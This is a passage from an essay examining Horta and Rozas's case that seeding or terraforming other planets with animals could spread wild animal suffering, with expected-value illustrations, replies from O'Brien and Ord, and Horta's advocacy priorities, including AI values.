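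The reply to the logger argument strengthens this point. Suppose mirrors in orbit kept Mars warm enough for animals. People could remove the mirrors, but every animal there would then freeze. If it is wrong to exterminate wild animals on Earth, it would be wrong on Mars too, so it might be wrong to end a biosphere even if people were physically able to.

In *To seed or not to seed* (2025), Soryl and Sandberg cite this possible irreversibility when they call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia, at least until people can predict its long-term outcomes. Read strictly, this condition could make the moratorium permanent, because people may never be able to predict three billion years of evolution. In *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), Caleb Peppiatt opposes any effectively irreversible colonisation of space until people have demonstrated robust ways to limit suffering.

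Waiting is not fully reversible either. Sivula points out that if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to send anything, and he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance that humanity does not survive the next century. As a simple illustration, suppose seeding has a probability p of being good, and a good outcome counts as +1, a bad one as −1 and not seeding as 0. Seeding now is then worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If a century of research would reveal the answer, waiting is worth 5p/6, because people would have a 5/6 chance of surviving and would seed only if the answer was favourable. Waiting is therefore better whenever p is below 6/7, or about 86%.

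If research had only an even chance of finding the answer, the threshold would fall to about 78%. If research could never find the answer, someone who already thought seeding was more likely to be good than bad would gain nothing by waiting. The threshold rises if the harm in the bad outcome would outweigh the benefit in the good one, as people who prioritize suffering believe.

Sivula takes both the value of life and the risk of extinction seriously, but he still advises humanity to abstain until the question of suffering has a satisfactory answer. He urges caution again in *Essays in space ethics* (2025). Horta and Rozas do not use the argument from irreversibility. Horta comes closest to it when he warns about farming animals in space.

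## Why Horta treats this as a long-term risk, and what he proposes

Nobody is ready to fill another planet with animals yet, but Horta thinks the risk of spreading wild animal suffering deserves attention now because almost all the animals it could affect would live long after the people who put them there. This makes it a concern for longtermists, most of whom have written mainly about humans.

### Two premises

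Horta and Rozas think longtermism requires only two premises, that people can influence the long-term future as well as the near term and that what happens in the long term is very important. They keep both premises weak so that people can accept them even if they think our influence is small or care more about the present.

Neither premise mentions humans, although many definitions of longtermism do, for instance by saying that humanity should survive or reach its full potential. Horta and Rozas regard these as goals that only some longtermists have. A longtermist could exclude animals by saying that their interests count for nothing, which Horta and Rozas reject as speciesism. Saying that animals count for less than humans would not be enough, because their interests would still have to be considered. A longtermist could also say that animals will not be affected much in the long run, a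 factual claim that most of the paper tries to refute.

In a note they go much further and endorse strong longtermism, the view that shaping the long-term future well should be our highest priority, in a version that focuses on the interests of individuals. They accept that everyone who will exist deserves equal concern and that vastly more individuals will live in the long-term future than live now or will live soon. Someone who sees the far future as only one priority among several can still think that populating Mars with animals would be a terrible mistake.

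O'Brien (2024) defends a similar position at greater length in *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*, which Animal Ethics funded and Horta commented on. He replies to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that helping a person can have lasting benefits because that person may go on to help others, while the benefit of helping an animal ends with the animal. O'Brien grants that this may be true of giving painkillers to animals on a factory farm. But abolishing factory farming would spare animals for as long as the farms would otherwise have lasted. Preventing a new living world would also have lasting benefits, all of them in the future.

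### Use and indifference

Horta and Rozas distinguish two ways in which humans harm animals without wishing them ill. One is using them as resources. People kill over eighty billion land vertebrates and about two trillion aquatic vertebrates a year for this, and Horta and Rozas fear that in the future people will farm more small animals and engineer new animals for human use.

The other is indifference. People cause some harm as a side effect of something else, and allow other harm that they could have prevented. Wild animal suffering and its spread to space both belong in this category. For example, someone who stocks a Martian lake with fish doesn't want the young to starve and gains nothing when they do.

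This makes the harm easier to prevent in one respect, because people who terraform a planet might lose little by leaving animals out, while a farmer who gives up keeping hens loses an income. But it also makes the harm easier to overlook, since wild animals on Mars would produce nothing to boycott, unlike caged hens, whose eggs shoppers can refuse to buy.

### Three conditions for an s-risk

An unsigned page by Animal Ethics on the importance of the future gives three conditions that together create a risk of suffering on a large scale:

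1. A new technology could do great harm to a large group of beings.
2. The people who control it have some interest in using it.
3. Those people do not care what happens to the victims.

The page lists factory farming as one example. It also warns that wild animal suffering could spread to other areas but does not mention space.

Terraforming would meet the first condition if it included animals and if Horta is right about how most of them would live. It would probably meet the second, since some people want to settle Mars and others want life to flourish there for its own sake.

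The third condition fits less well. Someone who takes wildlife to another planet may care about animals and expect them to be happy there. Animal Ethics allows for this in announcing O'Brien's article, when it says that wild animal suffering could expand through lack of concern or through the mistaken belief that wild animals live good lives. The two causes need different remedies. Persuading people to care about animals will not stop someone who already cares but holds that mistaken belief, and who needs to learn how most young animals die.

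### How many animals

There are about 10¹⁵ vertebrates in the oceans, according to Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals* (2025). As an illustration, suppose a terraformed planet would hold 1% as many, or 10¹³, and that the chance of such a planet ever existing is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of vertebrates alive there at any time is then

10¹³ × 1/1,000 = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion, a little more than the number of humans alive today. Both the 1% and the 1 in 1,000 are invented. They only show how a small chance can still yield a large expected number.

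The calculation also leaves out most of what one would need to know before acting on it. It includes the number of animals but not the quality of their lives, so it would be an argument for terraforming if their lives were good. It leaves out invertebrates, as well as how much a fish's suffering matters compared with a human's. It also leaves out whether anyone can change the odds. The expected ten billion is a reason to run a campaign only if the campaign would lower the chance. Cutting the chance by a tenth, for example, would reduce the expected number by one billion.

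One planet of this kind would not amount to an s-risk, which requires far more suffering than there has been so far. O'Brien notes that sentient animals have lived on Earth for around half a billion years. If Earth had always had as many vertebrates as it does today, fifty planets would each have to sustain 1% of that number for a billion years to match that history. The fear of astronomical suffering therefore depends on life spreading to a great many worlds, and Mars matters mainly as a possible first step.

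O'Brien does his own calculation, assuming that ten trillion wild animals die on Earth each year after one minute of net suffering each, which he considers extremely conservative. That comes to about 19 million years of suffering per year (he writes 18.2 million). If a second planet had as much for a billion years, the total would be 19 quadrillion years. Reducing the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an expected 19 trillion years of suffering. He estimates that animals exploited for food endure about 16 billion years of suffering annually, so the reduction would prevent as much expected suffering as ending all suffering of this kind for over a thousand years.

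This result depends entirely on the assumption that wild animal suffering could last a billion years. By O'Brien's figures, the food industry causes more than 800 times as much suffering each year as wild nature does. Even with his higher estimate of a quadrillion wild deaths a year, it causes about eight times as much. If animal farming could also last a billion years, slightly reducing the chance of that would be worth more than the same reduction for wild animals. His figures give good reason to care about long-lasting harms, but they do not show that wild animals in space should take priority over farmed animals.

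### Will progress solve the problem?

Horta and Rozas see no reason to think it highly likely that people will treat animals much better by the time they can terraform a planet. They are answering the objection that technology may by then have removed the need to use animals, and moral progress the wish to. Technology can benefit humans and harm animals at the same time, as factory farming shows. And people who no longer want to use animals may still be indifferent to them, which is enough for wild animal suffering to spread through space exploration.

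Horta and Rozas add that moral progress, if it comes, will depend on people promoting concern for animals. They call it self-defeating to use future progress as a reason not to promote that concern, because doing so helps to prevent the progress.

They are right about anyone who expects progress to happen by itself, but their reply is weaker against someone who expects it to come from another source. For example, cheap cultured meat might end most animal farming, and people might then find it easier to take animals seriously. O'Brien answers that people could have such products and still prefer "natural" meat indefinitely. Progress might also come too late, since better attitudes in three hundred years would not stop somebody from seeding a planet in two hundred.

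O'Brien worries about Toby Ord's suggestion, in a 2020 book, that humanity could one day save species by taking them to other planets when Earth becomes uninhabitable. Ord almost certainly replied in a comment under O'Brien's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, since the commenter discusses these passages as his own and another user thanks "Prof. Ord". The commenter writes, "nor am I claiming that we should introduce animals to other planets." He says he only wanted to convey how much humanity could achieve, and that people should protect their potential and then think very hard about how to use it. He is not convinced that wild animal suffering makes the biosphere bad overall.

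Ord and Horta therefore partly agree about space, since neither wants anyone to send animals there without careful thought. Ord's plan works only if everyone able to send them waits until that thinking is done. Horta would add that people who still think only humans matter are likely to reach the wrong answer.

Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only moral agents we know of. O'Brien agrees that this gives animals a stake in human survival, since nobody else could ever help them on a large scale. But humans are also the only ones who could take animals to other planets, so whether human survival is good for wild animals depends partly on which of these humans do.

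### Can anyone steer the distant future?

A harder doubt is whether anything advocates do today will still make a difference in a thousand years. O'Brien answers by appealing to persistent states, conditions that tend to last once they begin. Human extinction is the standard example. If advocates can make the world more likely to enter a good persistent state instead of a bad one, they do not have to predict the next million years.

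A planet full of animals would probably stay that way, as animal life on Earth has survived several mass extinctions. A barren planet would probably not stay barren, because a successful campaign against seeding would have to succeed again in every later generation or change people's values for good.

O'Brien hopes for the latter. He thinks humanity may begin to settle space within the next century, and that if people reject speciesism before then, every settlement will start out with better values. Each would have to return to speciesism independently, and would have no farm animals to exploit. This is an advantage, but it weakens as the number of settlements grows. If each of a hundred settlements had a 1% chance of going back, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Even a settlement without farm animals would have microbes that it could send to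 other worlds.

Browning and Veit also think that changing human attitudes is among the most promising ways to help future animals. They acknowledge that animal welfare worldwide is at its worst even though attitudes towards animals are arguably better than ever. They blame human population growth and the spread of intensive farming, and say things would very probably be even worse if attitudes had not improved. That is plausible, and they can point to bans on veal crates and battery cages. But it also means that better attitudes have so far not been enough to offset the effects of technology and demand.

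### What Horta wants advocates to do

Horta mainly recommends challenging speciesism itself. In his book *Making a Stand for Animals* (2022), he points out that most of the animals we can affect do not exist yet, as Rozas (2023) explains in *Otro paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, a review of the Spanish edition. The best way to help animals may therefore be to spread arguments against speciesism, so that fewer people are speciesist in the future. Horta and Rozas cite pages 154 to 157 of the book as an example of longtermism that includes all sentient beings. On page 156, Horta urges readers to think for themselves rather than accept speciesism because the majority does.

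The passage did not convince Sandøe, who reviewed the book in 2023 under the same title, *Making a Stand for Animals*. Sandøe finds the tone moralistic and wishes Horta had discussed small steps away from speciesism. He expects animal welfare scientists to put the animals of the foreseeable future first.

Horta gave Q and Jojo an example to show why he disagrees with such priorities. In it, you can either get ten people to stop eating animals for reasons unrelated to animals, such as health, or get ten others to reject speciesism, although they would go on eating meat. Horta would choose the first ten if the world were going to end in two months. Since it isn't, he prefers the second ten, because they will talk to others, who will in turn influence more people.

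Whether the snowball grows depends on how persuasive these people are. If each new follower convinces two others, ten people will bring in twenty more, who will bring in another forty. If each convinces only half a person on average, the original ten will gain just ten followers in total before the growth stops. People who keep eating meat while calling it wrong may not be very persuasive.

Animal Ethics' *Wild animal suffering video course* argues that spreading concern for all sentient beings should help whatever happens, so advocates need not predict which dangers will arise. But it is hard to tell whether this work is making the spread of animals to space less likely. O'Brien suggests a more concrete measure, which Horta and Rozas do not propose. He wants an international body to ban the spread of nonhuman life to other worlds and enforce strict decontamination of spacecraft.

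Horta also wants advocates to act before harmful practices begin. Once an industry exists, its owners and workers have a living to defend. In the 2026 interview, Horta and colleagues discuss how advocates did nothing to prevent the industrial farming of land animals or fish. He thinks advocates are repeating the mistake with insect farms, which hardly anyone is trying to stop.

Artificial intelligence has become central to his advice. He told Q and Jojo in 2025 that AI systems may eventually be able to lock in attitudes towards animals, and that there may still be a "window of opportunity" to keep them from inheriting speciesism. In 2026 he added that language models already influence what people think, and that later systems will very probably inherit the values of current ones. He wants developers to train AI to be less speciesist. He also expects automation to make larger farms possible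 and to make fish farms profitable where labour now costs too much. Horta and Alba García Bernal made a 36-minute documentary on the subject, *AI & Animals* (2026).

### Where space ranks

Space is a small part of this programme. Horta mentioned it to Q and Jojo among several neglected topics, but he suggested that listeners read about wild animal suffering, AI and invertebrate farming. In the 2026 interview he says that the farming of aquatic animals and invertebrates and the use of AI in animal exploitation should be priorities. He mentions that climate change could increase the number of wild animals with bad lives, but does not bring up space.

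In 2020 an interviewer suggested to Horta that wild animals would be a small part of the far future, since artificial minds would probably be far more numerous. Horta tended to agree about the numbers, but said that work on wild animal suffering would help artificial minds too, because it teaches people to care about beings unlike themselves and about suffering that is nobody's fault. He argued that even if there were only a 5% chance of large-scale wild animal suffering in the future, and the benefit to artificial minds added another 2 or 3%, the cause should receive a corresponding share of funding and support, much more than it was getting. He thought the true figures were probably higher.

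Matching funding to probability is a doubtful rule, however. What matters is how much good the next donation would do, and a problem with a 5% chance could deserve far more or far less than 5% of the money. Horta's better argument is that so few people work on wild animal suffering that a little more support might achieve a lot. (He has an interest here, since he told the interviewer that Animal Ethics was underfunded.)

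Horta's decision to put AI and insect farming ahead of space makes sense, because companies are building AI systems and insect farms now, while nobody is building an ecosystem on Mars. Work on AI might also affect what happens to animals in space, if AI systems one day help plan settlements on other planets and their values influence whether anyone considers the animals. Horta does not make this connection in either interview. But his advice to act before a harmful practice begins suits terraforming especially well, because no industry depends on it yet.
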